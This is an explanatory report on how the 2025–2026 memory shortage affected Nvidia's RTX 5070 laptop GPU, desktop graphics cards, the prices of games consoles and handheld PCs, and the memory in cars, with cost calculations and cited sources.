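Nvidia was therefore already buying 3-gigabyte chips for its most expensive laptop graphics processor. In April it began using them in a mid-range one, the RTX 5070. Club386's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5070 laptop GPU now has 12GB of VRAM* reports that Nvidia confirmed nothing else about the processor had changed.

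### Why a shortage led to more memory

Nvidia said in April that "memory supply is constrained" and that the 12GB version would give laptop makers "access to an additional pool of memory". Most of its GeForce gaming processors use 2-gigabyte chips, so companies building laptops with the original RTX 5070 compete for those chips with the makers of nearly every other GeForce product. The 12GB version uses 3-gigabyte chips, which lets laptop makers build machines they would otherwise have to postpone.

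The statement shows that Nvidia saw memory as a limit on GeForce supply and meant to sell both versions side by side. Nvidia did not give a price or the size of the second pool. It also did not name the chips' manufacturer, so the 3-gigabyte chips could come from the same companies, and even the same factories, as the 2-gigabyte ones.

The larger chips only help if chipmakers were going to produce them anyway. Suppose they have 400 chips of each size ready. The 2-gigabyte chips are enough for 100 laptops, and the 3-gigabyte chips for another 100. But if the factories could have used the same silicon to make 600 more 2-gigabyte chips instead of the 400 larger ones, they would have supplied 150 extra laptops rather than 100, because a 12-gigabyte laptop uses 50% more memory than an 8-gigabyte one. Nvidia's argument is therefore sound over a few months, when chipmakers have already committed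 their production, but much weaker over a year or two, when they can change what they make.

Nvidia also had an ordinary commercial reason to add memory, since reviewers had complained about the 8 gigabytes on the RTX 5070 and its predecessor. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia RTX 5070 laptop GPU gets 12GB VRAM* presented the new version as a sign that the company was listening. The two explanations could both be true, but the complaints began before the shortage, so they do not explain why Nvidia acted in April 2026.

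In December 2025, however, Osthoff wrote in *Is 8 GB VRAM enough for modern games?* that Nvidia had cancelled a refresh of its laptop processors with 3-gigabyte chips because memory had become so expensive, and expected no refreshed Nvidia graphics cards before the end of 2026. The article cited no statement from Nvidia. Either the report was wrong about the RTX 5070 or Nvidia had changed its plans by April. A change would be understandable. High prices are a reason to put less memory in each laptop, but makers who cannot get enough of one chip at any reasonable price have a reason to use another, even if it costs more.

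### What 8 gigabytes can and cannot run

The two versions perform alike as long as a program fits in 8 gigabytes, because they have the same processor and bandwidth. Khan's *NVIDIA's Laptop RTX 5070 12 GB Matches The 8 GB Version* reports leaked results in which they matched in several synthetic benchmarks, which are standard test programs rather than games. We can learn little from these results about games that need more than 8 gigabytes, because on the 8GB version the processor has to keep fetching data from the laptop's much slower main memory.

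Osthoff tested six recent games on the 8-gigabyte version. Battlefield 6 ran smoothly at 1920 × 1080 pixels, but at 2560 × 1440 its average frame rate fell as the memory filled up, from 53 frames a second in the first run of the benchmark to about 30 in the second and 26 in the third. Each run took about a minute. DLSS, Nvidia's technique for drawing a smaller image and enlarging it with AI, raised the starting rate to 70, but it fell to 35 by the third run. Large multiplayer battles slowed down in the same way, while small ones ran fine.

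Indiana Jones and the Great Circle could crash at 1920 × 1080 on the High setting. Osthoff measured how much graphics memory the game used.

| Graphics setting | 1920 × 1080 | 2560 × 1440 | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 6.9 GB | 7.3 GB | 8.9 GB |
| High | 8.3 GB | 8.7 GB | 10 GB |
| Very High | 9.3 GB | 9.7 GB | 11 GB |

Only two of these nine combinations fit in 8 gigabytes, but all nine fit in 12. With ray tracing, which calculates how light moves through a scene, the highest of them needs about 15 gigabytes, more than either version has.

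The other four games were much less of a problem. Call of Duty: Black Ops 7 displayed memory warnings but played normally. Assassin's Creed Shadows stuttered occasionally at 2560 × 1440, though not enough to spoil it. At its highest settings, F1 2025 was too demanding for the processor, so more memory would not have helped. Cyberpunk 2077 ran short of memory only at 4K. Osthoff concluded that people can still enjoy modern games with 8 gigabytes if they accept lower settings in a few of them.

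Osthoff's tests are good evidence of where 8 gigabytes is too little, but they don't measure what the 12-gigabyte RTX 5070 gains from its extra memory, because he ran them before that card existed. For comparison he used an RTX 5070 Ti, which has the same 12 gigabytes but a faster processor. Even 12 gigabytes may not be quite enough for Battlefield 6. The game's own monitor showed it using 12.9 gigabytes, and the excess was presumably held in main memory.

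The memory limit is stricter for local AI models, because a model that does not fit slows down sharply or fails to run. bestware's *What are the benefits of 12 GB of VRAM*, from a shop that sells the new version, explains that a language model needs memory both for its parameters and for the results it stores for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation, so longer conversations take more memory.

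A language model with 14 billion parameters, each stored in 4 bits, occupies 7 gigabytes. If it has 40 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, each token adds about 164 kilobytes. A document of 16,000 tokens, or roughly 12,000 English words, adds 2.6 gigabytes, for a total of 9.6 gigabytes. The 12-gigabyte version has more than enough room for that. On the 8-gigabyte version, the user would have to shorten the document, compress the model further or move part of it to main memory. A model half the size would fit on either version and would run no faster on the 12-gigabyte one.

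### Price and availability

XMG, a German laptop brand, expected to ship laptops with the 12-gigabyte RTX 5070 from about June 2026. In April it warned that they could cost almost as much as those with the RTX 5070 Ti, Notebookcheck reports. Tom's Guide had hoped to see the 12-gigabyte chip in laptops priced from $1,200 to $1,500.

By July the new version was on sale in at least one much more expensive laptop, Lenovo's Legion 7a, which cost $3,375 with the 12-gigabyte chip, according to Nasir (2026) in *Lenovo's Legion 7a gaming laptop now comes with an RTX 5070 12GB*. Part of that price was due to the laptop's processor, one of AMD's better ones. The chip had also appeared in the specifications of cheaper laptops such as the LOQ 17, according to Lilly (2026) in *Lenovo LOQ 17 Gaming Laptop Levels Up With New 12GB RTX 5070*.

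Discounts on RTX 5070 Ti laptops leave only a narrow price range for the 12GB RTX 5070. In October, a sponsored deal in Tom's Hardware's *This RTX 5070 gaming laptop is still the absolute best $1,299* (2026) offered a laptop with an RTX 5070, probably the 8GB version, for $1,299. Four days later, Walmart was selling a Gigabyte laptop with the 5070 Ti for $1,449, after a $700 cut (Warwick, 2026, *Get an RTX 5070 Ti gaming laptop for just $1,449*). Notebookcheck's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Ti Laptop* found that the 5070 Ti has 75% more memory bandwidth than either version of the RTX 5070 and is about 15% faster in games.

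The two offers were $150 apart, and a laptop with the 12-gigabyte RTX 5070 would have to be priced between them. If GDDR7 cost the same as DDR5 did in September, about $24 a gigabyte, the extra 4 gigabytes would add $96. That would bring the laptop to $1,395 before any extra profit, only $54 less than the faster one. GDDR7 normally costs more than DDR5, which would narrow the gap further. XMG's warning therefore looks reasonable, at least while such discounts last.

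These offers may not last, because shops were partly selling older stock. In late November an Asus laptop with the 5070 Ti cost $1,749 after a $550 discount (Bendle, 2026, *Hit this RTX 5070 Ti-powered gaming laptop deal at Best Buy*). It is a different model from Walmart's, so the $300 difference is not a price rise. At $1,400, a laptop with the 12-gigabyte RTX 5070 would be a sensible choice compared with the Asus, but a poor one compared with Walmart's offer. The 12-gigabyte version is most useful to someone who needs more than 8 gigabytes for a particular game or AI model and cannot find a discounted 5070 Ti.

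### Desktop cards

A desktop graphics card is a separate circuit board that holds a graphics processor, its memory and a cooler. Companies such as Asus and MSI build most of these cards with processors from Nvidia or AMD. Nvidia and AMD each suggest a retail price at launch, but board makers and shops can charge more, and they have a reason to when memory costs rise.

Some cards have far more memory for their price than others. The table compares each card's 2025 US launch price with the cost of the same amount of DRAM at DDR5 contract prices. Graphics memory is priced separately from DDR5, so the last two columns are only a rough guide.

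| Card | Memory | Launch price | DRAM at October 2025 prices | DRAM at September 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5060 | 8 GB | $299 | $35 | $192 |
| Nvidia RTX 5060 Ti | 16 GB | $429 | $70 | $384 |
| Nvidia RTX 5070 | 12 GB | $549 | $52 | $288 |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | 16 GB | $999 | $70 | $384 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $139 | $768 |
| AMD RX 9060 XT | 16 GB | $349 | $70 | $384 |
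| AMD RX 9070 XT | 16 GB | $599 | $70 | $384 |

At September's prices, the memory for a 16-gigabyte RX 9060 XT would have cost more than the card's $349 launch price. Even at $15 a gigabyte, about the average for all DRAM in the third quarter, it would have cost around $243, or 70% of the launch price. That would leave $106 for the processor, the board, the cooler and the shop's margin. A company cannot keep selling the card at $349 unless it has much cheaper memory under contract or in stock. The RTX 5080 has the same amount of memory, but its launch price leaves far more money for the other parts and the margin.

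A company short of memory chips also earns more by putting them in 8-gigabyte cards. The 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti uses eight chips, enough for two of the 8-gigabyte version, which launched at $379. Those two cards would bring in $758 at retail, compared with $429 for the single 16-gigabyte card. The second card needs its own processor and board, but these are not in short supply. AMD faces the same choice with the RX 9060 XT, whose 8-gigabyte version launched at $299.

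Larger memory chips could ease this for Nvidia. On a desktop card with a 128-bit connection, four 3-gigabyte chips would give 12 gigabytes, enough for most of the settings that overwhelmed the 8-gigabyte laptop, using half as many chips as the 16-gigabyte version. The same change would take the desktop RTX 5070 from 12 to 18 gigabytes and the RTX 5080 from 16 to 24. The case for changing those two is weaker because few games need the added memory and each extra gigabyte is currently expensive.

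AMD cannot do the same with its current cards because they use GDDR6, the previous generation of graphics memory, whose chips hold at most 2 gigabytes. A 128-bit AMD card can therefore have only 8 or 16 gigabytes. By using GDDR6, AMD avoids competing directly with Nvidia for GDDR7, but chipmakers could phase out GDDR6, as they have been doing with DDR4 and LPDDR4X.

### What Nvidia earns from games and from data centres

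Games are now a small part of Nvidia's business. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue, or 93%, and a division called Edge Computing brought in the other $8.2 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Gaming must be part of Edge Computing, so it made up at most 7% of revenue.

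Edge Computing revenue still grew by 42% in a year, so Nvidia has not simply abandoned that business. The figure includes products other than gaming processors and reflects both price and volume, so Nvidia could have sold fewer gaming processors at higher prices. Edge Computing revenue grew by about $2.4 billion, while Blackwood (2026) calculates in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that data-centre revenue grew by $56.4 billion.

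Nvidia's revenue per gigabyte of memory is harder to work out because the company has not published an average price for its Vera Rubin systems, but older prices give a rough idea. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a processor from the previous generation, Blackwell, would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The B200 version has 192 gigabytes of HBM, so that is about $155 to $210 a gigabyte. At launch prices, the desktop RTX 5070 costs $46 a gigabyte and the RTX 5090 costs $62.

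On these figures, a gigabyte in a data-centre processor brings in roughly three times as much as one in a gaming card. But HBM takes about three times as much wafer per gigabyte. Adjusted for that, the advantage nearly disappears, with the B200 bringing in around $50 to $70 per gigabyte, compared with $46 and $62 for the gaming cards. Nvidia's actual advantage is larger, because a card's retail price also pays the board maker and the shop. If Nvidia received half the retail price, data-centre processors would earn it about twice as much from the same wafers. That gives Nvidia a strong incentive to put data centres first, though a much weaker one than a comparison of the two divisions' revenue suggests.

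Nvidia also cannot use GDDR7 chips in processors designed for HBM, so making fewer gaming cards would not give it more memory for Vera Rubin until the memory makers changed their production. Gaming cards compete more immediately with professional workstation cards, which also use GDDR7. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 workstation card has 96 gigabytes of it in 32 chips of 3 gigabytes, as many chips as eight laptops with the new RTX 5070 would need. The card cost about $8,500 when it came out in 2025, or $89 per gigabyte of memory. Nvidia's more profitable customers were therefore already using the "additional pool" of memory that it opened to laptop makers in April.

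Nvidia can reserve memory in advance more easily than most companies. Its supply commitments, the purchases it has promised to make, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. These cover all kinds of parts and manufacturing, mostly for data centres judging by its sales, so they do not guarantee supplies for gaming cards. Huang once called the scarcity of memory "fantastic" for the company, according to Tom's Guide. A shortage also puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage because they cannot commit such sums.

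Nvidia still expects its gross margin to fall, from 74.9% in the October quarter to 71–72% in the next, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. On expected revenue of $130 billion, that drop would reduce gross profit by $4–5 billion, about half of Edge Computing's sales in the October quarter. Memory is probably one cause, along with the cost of starting Vera Rubin production. Rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the financial year that begins in early 2027, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

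## Games consoles and handheld gaming devices

The PlayStation 5 still has the 16 gigabytes of DRAM it launched with in 2020. Developers write and test their games for that amount, so a PS5 with 12 gigabytes would fail to run many games that people already own. A laptop maker can cut memory from 16 gigabytes to 8 and still sell a working laptop, but a console maker has to keep the original amount for as long as it sells the console.

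Storage is easier to reduce than RAM, because a smaller drive only limits how many games fit on it. When memory becomes expensive, a console maker can offer less storage, raise the price, accept a bigger loss or delay a product that isn't out yet. Each of these happened in 2026.

### How console makers earn their money

Most console makers earn little or nothing on the sale of the console itself. When Microsoft announced its 2026 price increase, Xbox said that consoles, unlike phones and computers, typically sell "for less than they cost to make". Makers profit later from games and subscriptions. They usually keep about 30% of the price of other companies' games sold in their online shops, or $21 of a $70 game. If memory adds $180 to the cost of a console and the maker absorbs it all, the owner has to buy almost nine extra games at that price to cover it.

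Console makers count on parts becoming cheaper over time. The PlayStation 4's price fell from $399 in 2013 to $299 in 2016, but the price of the PS5 with a disc drive has risen from $499.99 in 2020 to $649.99.

How much a company will pay to win a new customer depends on the age of its console. In February 2026, Sony told investors that most of its games revenue would come from software and network services, "which will not be affected by memory prices" (D'Angelo, 2026). Its chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, later told the Wall Street Journal that the shortage had come at a fairly good time. The PS5 was in the second half of its life, so Sony did not need new buyers at any cost and could try to earn more from existing ones, according to PCWPlus' *A Sony szerint „szerencsés” időben jött a memóriahiány a PS5 szempontjából*. Nintendo is in the opposite position because its Switch 2 came out in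 June 2025, and anyone who doesn't buy one now may not buy its games for years.

### Price changes from October 2025 to September 2026

The table gives US list prices, except for Sony's temporary Black Friday offer.

| Date | Device | Old price | New price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | Xbox Series X, 2 TB | $729.99 | $799.99 | +10% |
| November 2025 | PS5, Black Friday offer | $549.99 | $449.99 | −18% |
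| 2 April 2026 | PS5 | $549.99 | $649.99 | +18% |
| 2 April 2026 | PS5 Digital Edition | $499.99 | $599.99 | +20% |
| 2 April 2026 | PS5 Pro | $749.99 | $899.99 | +20% |
| 1 August 2026 | Xbox Series S, 512 GB | $399.99 | $499.99 | +25% |
| 1 August 2026 | Xbox Series S, 1 TB | $449.99 | $599.99 | +33% |
| 1 August 2026 | Xbox Series X Digital, 1 TB | $599.99 | $749.99 | +25% |
| 1 August 2026 | Xbox Series X, 1 TB | $649.99 | $799.99 | +23% |
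| 1 September 2026 | Switch 2 | $449.99 | $499.99 | +11% |

Microsoft raised US Xbox prices by $20 to $70 in October 2025 and blamed the "macroeconomic environment", according to DLCompare's *Microsoft hikes US Xbox prices across all models due to tariffs*. TweakTown's *Xbox price increased in US for second time this year* attributes the increase to tariffs and component costs.

The next month, Sony cut the price of the PS5 by $100 for Black Friday. Memory prices were already rising, but Sony had presumably built those consoles with chips it bought earlier, and a discount before Christmas attracts customers who will then buy games. By April, a PS5 cost $200 more than it had on Black Friday, an increase of 44% in about five months.

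In February Sony's finance chief, Lin Tao, said the company could already secure the minimum amount of memory it needed through the 2026 holiday season, according to AllMind AI's *Sony Q3 2025 Sony Group Corp Earnings Call*. Automaton's *Sony plans to minimize effect of rising PlayStation 5 memory costs* reports that she planned to limit the effect of higher memory costs by earning more from software and network services. As with HP's supply agreements, securing enough memory did not lock in the old price, and two months later Sony raised PS5 prices around the world.

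| Market | PS5, old price | PS5, April 2026 | Change | PS5 Pro, old price | PS5 Pro, April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $549.99 | $649.99 | +18% | $749.99 | $899.99 | +20% |
| Britain | £479.99 | £569.99 | +19% | £699.99 | £789.99 | +13% |
| Euro area | €549.99 | €649.99 | +18% | €799.99 | €899.99 | +13% |
| Japan | ¥79,980 | ¥97,980 | +23% | ¥119,980 | ¥137,980 | +15% |

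The price of the PlayStation Portal, a handheld device for playing streamed games, rose from $199.99 to $249.99. New prices in South-East Asia followed on 1 May, with the standard PS5 at 849 Singapore dollars, according to PlayStation's *(For Southeast Asia) New Price Changes for PS5, PS5 Pro*.

In its announcement, Sony cited "continued pressures in the global economic landscape" but did not mention memory. It had blamed a similar "challenging economic environment" for a US price increase in August 2025. PC Gamer nevertheless assumed in *Sony hikes the PS5 price by $100, PS5 Pro by $150* that memory was partly responsible. In June, the head of PlayStation, Hideaki Nishino, said Sony could not absorb every increase in component costs, according to GamingBolt's *PlayStation President Says Sony Can’t “Absorb All Component Cost Increases”*.

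Microsoft openly blamed memory and storage for its August increase, which applied worldwide. It added $100 to the price of consoles with 512 gigabytes of storage and $150 to those with 1 terabyte, and dropped the 2-terabyte model. Stewart (2026), in *Xbox Consoles Are Getting Another Price Increase In August*, calculated the US prices in the table from these amounts. Microsoft also announced interest-free financing for up to 12 months and plans to sell more used consoles through shops. Some players may still be unable to afford a console. *'If a console breaks I can't afford another'* (Wood, 2026) takes its headline from a reaction it quotes to the increase in Britain.

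Nintendo gave buyers plenty of notice before raising the Switch 2's US price in September, including warnings on screens in shops, according to TechRadar's *Nintendo has started reminding customers about its big Switch 2 price rise*. A bundle that included one of three games ended the day before the increase, according to SoVis Games' *Nintendo Switch 2 Price Increase September 1, 2026* (2026). In November, Nintendo said it had enough memory and no plans for another increase, My Nintendo News reported in *Nintendo not considering Switch 2 price increase* (2026), but it may reconsider if the shortage gets worse, according to Lilly's *No, Nintendo Did Not Rule Out Future Switch 2 Price Hikes* (2026).

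### The delay and price of Valve's Steam Machine

Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, announced the Steam Machine in November 2025. It meant to release this small gaming PC for the living room in early 2026. *Steam Machine Launches Above $ 1000* (Parreno, 2026) reports that Valve had planned the product expecting PC parts to get cheaper and easier to find. The shortage delayed the launch, and Valve did not reveal the price until 22 June.

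Valve's Steam Machine cost $1,049 with 512 gigabytes of storage and $1,349 with 2 terabytes, both without a controller. Valve said its original price was "no longer viable" (Lowry, 2026, *Valve's Steam Machine is so expensive*). Its engineers estimated that the cheaper version could have cost about $300 less without the shortage (Koselke, 2026, *Valve's $1,049 Steam Machine could've cost around $300 less*). By that estimate, the shortage raised the price by about 40%, from about $749. Valve never published the earlier price and has an interest in blaming its suppliers, but the increase is plausible given the memory in the machine.

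Valve could also get parts for only a limited number of machines. It took reservations and then chose buyers at random, which makes it harder for resellers to buy up the stock. In July, Valve said the memory crisis was "still getting worse", according to GamesRadar+'s *The Steam Machine's $1,000+ price tag is unlikely to come down*.

Valve earns money from games, as Sony does, but has less reason to sell hardware at a loss. The Steam Machine is an ordinary PC that can run other software, so a company could buy subsidised machines for office work and never buy a game.

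Valve and Microsoft now charge almost the same per gigabyte for extra storage. Valve's larger version costs $300 more for an additional 1.5 terabytes, or about 20 cents a gigabyte. Microsoft charges $100 more for an Xbox Series S with 1 terabyte instead of 512 gigabytes, up from $50, which is also about 20 cents a gigabyte. The Wall Street Journal's estimate for the flash in the iPhone 18 Pro works out to 20 cents a gigabyte too, so both companies seem to sell extra storage at roughly what it costs them. Adding a drive later is not an easy way to save money either, because a drive that fits the PS5 rose from about $125 in June 2025 to $250 a year later, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft blames "components crisis" for rising Xbox prices amidst AI greed*.

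### What the memory in an Xbox Series X costs

The 1-terabyte Xbox Series X has 16 gigabytes of GDDR6 graphics memory. In place of GDDR6 prices, the calculation below uses DDR5 contract prices of $4.35 a gigabyte in October 2025 and $24 in September 2026. For flash storage, it uses the Wall Street Journal's iPhone estimates of about 5 cents a gigabyte for the 2025 model and 20 cents for the 2026 model. It leaves out the drive's controller chip and assumes that Microsoft pays these prices and has no older stock.

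| | October 2025 | September 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB of DRAM | $70 | $384 | $314 |
| 1 TB of flash | $52 | $204 | $152 |
| Memory and storage | $122 | $588 | $466 |
| US retail price | $649.99 | $799.99 | $150 |

On these assumptions, Microsoft passed on 32% of the cost increase and now loses another $316 on every console, even if shops take none of the extra $150. The added loss is probably smaller, because Microsoft has described a smaller rise in costs. On 25 June, Xbox put the increase in memory and storage prices at "more than 2.5x". At 2.5x, parts that originally cost $122 would now cost $305, and the $150 price rise would cover 82% of the extra $183.

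A memo Microsoft published two weeks earlier implies a larger rise. In Xbox's *Next 100 Days* (2026), the division's chief executive, Asha Sharma, and its head of content, Matt Booty, wrote that storage components cost more than twice as much in February as they had the previous autumn, and that these costs had "since doubled again". Memory had followed a similar path. Costs would then have more than quadrupled, or reached $488 for the Series X, and the console's price increase would cover 41% of the extra cost. The memo may have used suppliers' latest quotes and the announcement an average, but neither explains its figure.

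The Steam Machine provides a rough check on Microsoft's two figures. Its 24 gigabytes of DRAM and 512 gigabytes of flash would have cost about $130 in October 2025. If the shortage added $300 to that, they cost 3.3 times as much by June, which is between the two figures. Microsoft therefore probably passed on about half of the increase.

In both statements, Microsoft expects memory and storage prices to reach about five times their 2025 level by late 2027. The memory and storage in a Series X would then cost about $610, up from the $305 in the June announcement. Microsoft would have to raise the console's price by another $305 to keep its loss on each one the same.

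Sony's figures are harder to reconcile with these costs. The standard PS5 has as much DRAM and storage as the Series X, but Sony raised its US price by only $100. In July, Sony still expected hardware profitability in the year to March 2027 to be similar to the previous year's, according to its *Q1FY2026 Consolidated Financial Results* (2026). Sony may have bought memory early or found savings elsewhere. It could also limit its total losses by making fewer consoles, as Push Square suggested in June in *Sony May Mitigate Hardware Pricing Nightmare by Simply Selling Fewer PS5s* (2026).

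Nintendo appears to be absorbing more of the cost. The Switch 2 has 12 gigabytes of low-power DRAM and 256 gigabytes of flash, about as much as a base iPhone 18 Pro. The Wall Street Journal estimates that the memory in that phone went up by $144. If Nintendo's costs rose by as much, its $50 price increase covers about a third of the rise. Nintendo may be paying less because it bought memory in advance, but a small increase also makes sense because most Switch 2 sales are still to come.

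### Handheld gaming PCs

Handheld gaming PCs, such as Valve's Steam Deck and Asus's ROG Xbox Ally X, run ordinary PC games. They usually have more memory than the Switch 2. Their graphics processor shares that memory with the rest of the system, so many games would not run if it were cut to 8 gigabytes.

Asus's ROG Xbox Ally X launched in October 2025 at $999.99, with 24 gigabytes of DRAM and 1 terabyte of storage. At the prices used for the Series X, that memory and storage cost about $156 at launch. Microsoft's lower estimate of the increase would add about $234 to that cost. Asus doesn't own the shops that sell the games, so it has much less reason than Nintendo to absorb the increase.

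Valve earns money when Steam Deck owners buy games, but it could not get enough parts. In December 2025 it stopped making its cheapest model, which cost $399. By February 2026 it was warning buyers that the newer OLED version would sell out at times because of the memory and storage shortage.

### Tariffs and exchange rates

US import tariffs raised American console prices in 2025 but do not explain the increases of 2026. Sony's August 2025 and Microsoft's October 2025 increases applied only in the United States. The PS5 and Xbox increases of 2026 also applied in countries that do not charge those tariffs. By then, Sony was receiving US tariff refunds, which it listed among the reasons for its higher games profit from April to June 2026.

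Exchange rates matter most in Japan. The average price of a dollar rose from 144.6 yen in the second quarter of 2025 to 159.3 yen a year later, according to Sony. Chipmakers generally price memory in dollars, so the same chip would have cost a Japanese company 10% more in yen even without a shortage. Sony would have had to raise the price of a ¥79,980 PS5 to about ¥88,100 to keep its value in dollars the same. The weaker yen can therefore account for about ¥8,100 of the ¥18,000 increase. The euro rose slightly against the dollar over the same period, so exchange rates cannot explain the increase in Europe.

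### Fewer consoles, higher profits at Sony

Sony shipped about 5.7 million PS5s in the first nine months of 2026, 38% fewer than the roughly 9.2 million it shipped in the same months of 2025. Total shipments had reached 84.2 million by September 2025 (WN Hub, *PlayStation reports a rise in first-half sales*), 92.2 million by December and 97.9 million by September 2026 (Nelva, 2026, *PS5 Sales Pass 97.9 Million Units*). The memory shortage does not explain the whole drop in shipments, because the price increase came only in April and sales of a console in its sixth year usually decline anyway.

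Limited supply, rather than weak demand, may explain some of the missing sales. Dent (2026), in *Sony is selling more PS5 games*, described the PS5 in November as expensive and hard to get. In July, however, Sony said it had secured enough memory for its "projected sales volume". Both statements can be true if Sony projected fewer sales than it could have made.

Operating profit at Sony's games business still rose 83% from a year earlier, to ¥220.1 billion, in the July to September quarter (Takahashi, 2026, *Sony's game division profits rose 83% in September quarter*, GameBusiness.jp). Network services and software sales both grew, but one-off costs had also lowered profit in the 2025 quarter. These came to about ¥50 billion, judging by the amounts in GamesMarket's *Sony reports strong figures from the PlayStation segment*, and covered a write-down of Sony's game studio Bungie and a correction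 to development costs. Without them, profit would have grown by about 29%.

In the previous quarter, profit rose by ¥54.1 billion, including ¥19.1 billion from exchange rates. Sony did not say how much came from tariff refunds. In July it raised its forecast for the games division's annual profit from ¥600 billion to ¥660 billion, citing the refunds and the weaker yen among its reasons. It raised the forecast again in November.

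Microsoft has less room to absorb losses. In its June memo, the company put Xbox's margin for the financial year at about 3% and admitted that it could not meet demand for consoles. When Xbox cut jobs in July, Sharma told Fortune (2026) that "a healthy Xbox could weather the shock of the hardware crisis". She also blamed an overextended group of studios and too much reliance on outside suppliers, so the shortage worsened problems that Xbox already had. Tom's Guide points out that Microsoft's AI data centres helped cause the shortage that the company blames for Xbox prices.

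Switch 2 sales have also fallen, but it is hard to tell how much the memory shortage contributed. The 2025 figures include the launch, when the most eager customers bought the console, and the higher US price applied for only the last month of Nintendo's April–September half-year.

### The next PlayStation and Xbox

As of May, Sony had not decided when to launch the PlayStation 6, according to a headline listed by NewMaxx (2026), *PS6 Launch Timing Remains Undecided as Memory Shortages Persist*. Sony's results for April to June list investment in a "next-generation platform" among its rising costs, so it is spending money on the project.

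Harper (2026), in *Sony's PlayStation 6 Could Top $1K As Memory Costs Spiral*, expects the console to cost well above $1,000. This is speculation, but memory prices make it conceivable. The PS5 has twice as much DRAM as the PS4. If Sony doubled it again to 32 gigabytes, the DRAM would cost $768 at September's DDR5 contract price, or $486 at the average price of all DRAM in the third quarter. But Sony will pay the prices of the year it builds the console, and it could still choose less memory because developers have not yet finished games for it.

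In the June memo, Microsoft commits to its next console, Helix, but says that Xbox needs "a new business model and partnerships for hardware", which could mean a higher price, a smaller subsidy or other companies building the machines. CGMagazine's *A New Xbox Memo Points to a Tough Reset* took the memo's mention of the 2027 holiday season as a hint that Helix will launch then. This is only an inference, because the mention could also refer to buying memory for any current Xboxes Microsoft sells that season.

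Sony can afford to delay its next console more easily than Microsoft can. Each year of delay gives memory prices time to fall while tens of millions of PS5 owners keep buying games. Microsoft would spend that year selling consoles that cost more to build than they did in 2025, with a much smaller profit to cover the losses.

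## Cars

The smallest cars built in 2025 contained about $24 worth of DRAM on average, according to Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S (2025) of the research firm S&P Global Mobility. That is close to the $23 of memory in Counterpoint's model of a cheap phone. A rise in memory prices therefore adds about the same amount to the cost of each, but the car sells for about a hundred times as much. Carmakers can afford higher memory prices far more easily than phone makers can, and many of the warnings they received in 2026 were about running out of memory.

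### What memory does in a car

Most of a car's DRAM is in the cockpit computer and the driver-assistance system. The cockpit computer runs the screens, navigation and voice control. The driver-assistance system combines camera images with readings from radar and, in some cars, lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It holds this data in DRAM while it calculates whether to brake or steer. Flash memory stores the software, maps and recorded data, such as sensor readings from just before a crash.

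Tom's Hardware's *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* (2026) gives a British manufacturer's figures for the memory in 2026 models. It also includes Micron's prediction for cars with Level 4 autonomy, which drive themselves within set limits without a person watching the road.

| System | Memory |
|---|---|
| Infotainment (screens, navigation, audio) | 4–16 GB |
| Driver assistance and safety | 8–32 GB |
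| One central computer in place of separate systems | 16–64 GB or more |
| Level 4 autonomy | at least 300 GB |

In 2023 Micron estimated that the average car contained 90 gigabytes of DRAM and flash combined, and expected this to reach 278 gigabytes by 2026, with up to 2 terabytes in expensive models. Most of that must be flash, since ordinary systems contain much less DRAM than these totals.

Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S estimate that, at 2025 prices, a basic car contains less than $10 worth of DRAM and some premium cars more than $150. By February 2026, mid-range and high-end cars contained $90 to $220 worth of memory chips and premium ones more than $500, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service. S&P Global (2026) found that Tesla and China's electric-car start-ups are among the most exposed carmakers because they fit large displays and automated driving as standard.

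### The added cost as a share of the price

By the second quarter of 2026, the memory in the cheap phone cost about 3.35 times as much as it had at the end of 2025. The table applies the same increase to the DRAM in two cars. The prices of the phone and both cars are assumptions.

| | Price | Memory in 2025 | Added cost | Share of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap phone | $150 | $23 | $54 | 36% |
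| Small car | $15,000 | $24 | $56 | 0.4% |
| Premium car | $50,000 | $150 | $352 | 0.7% |

The car figures leave out flash, but even if flash doubled the small car's increase, the increase would still be under 1% of the car's price. Memory prices may also have risen less for carmakers than for phone makers. Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S expected prices in new contracts to rise by 70–100% in 2026, and a doubling would add only $24 to the small car. *Chip scarcity assaults auto industry amid the worsening Nexperia and DRAM crisis* also assumes that the cost of DRAM in a premium electric car doubles, from $200 to $400, and puts the total at no more than 1% of what a car like the Tesla Model 3 costs to build.

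### Why such a cheap part can stop production

A factory cannot finish a car without its cockpit computer, which needs DRAM to start. Carmakers in China earned 3.3% on their sales in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits*. At that margin, a $15,000 car earns about $500 in profit, so a carmaker missing a $24 set of chips would do better to pay several times the usual price than to leave the car unfinished.

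Bouchaud and Hrishikesh S therefore expected chipmakers to sell carmakers the memory they needed in 2026 and 2027, as long as carmakers paid as much per wafer as other customers. S&P Global found in May that this was still true, though it called the stability of supply fragile.

Carmakers have little bargaining power. They buy less than 10% of the world's DRAM, according to Internet Info Agency (2026), and Samsung, SK hynix and Micron supply 88% of what they buy. Wu Yongqiao, who runs the parts supplier Bosch's intelligent driving and control division in China, said in November that the main makers of automotive memory charge the same prices everywhere, so "no one can negotiate". S&P Global Mobility (2026) expects demand for car memory to grow by close to 20% a year until 2031, but higher prices account for part of that growth.

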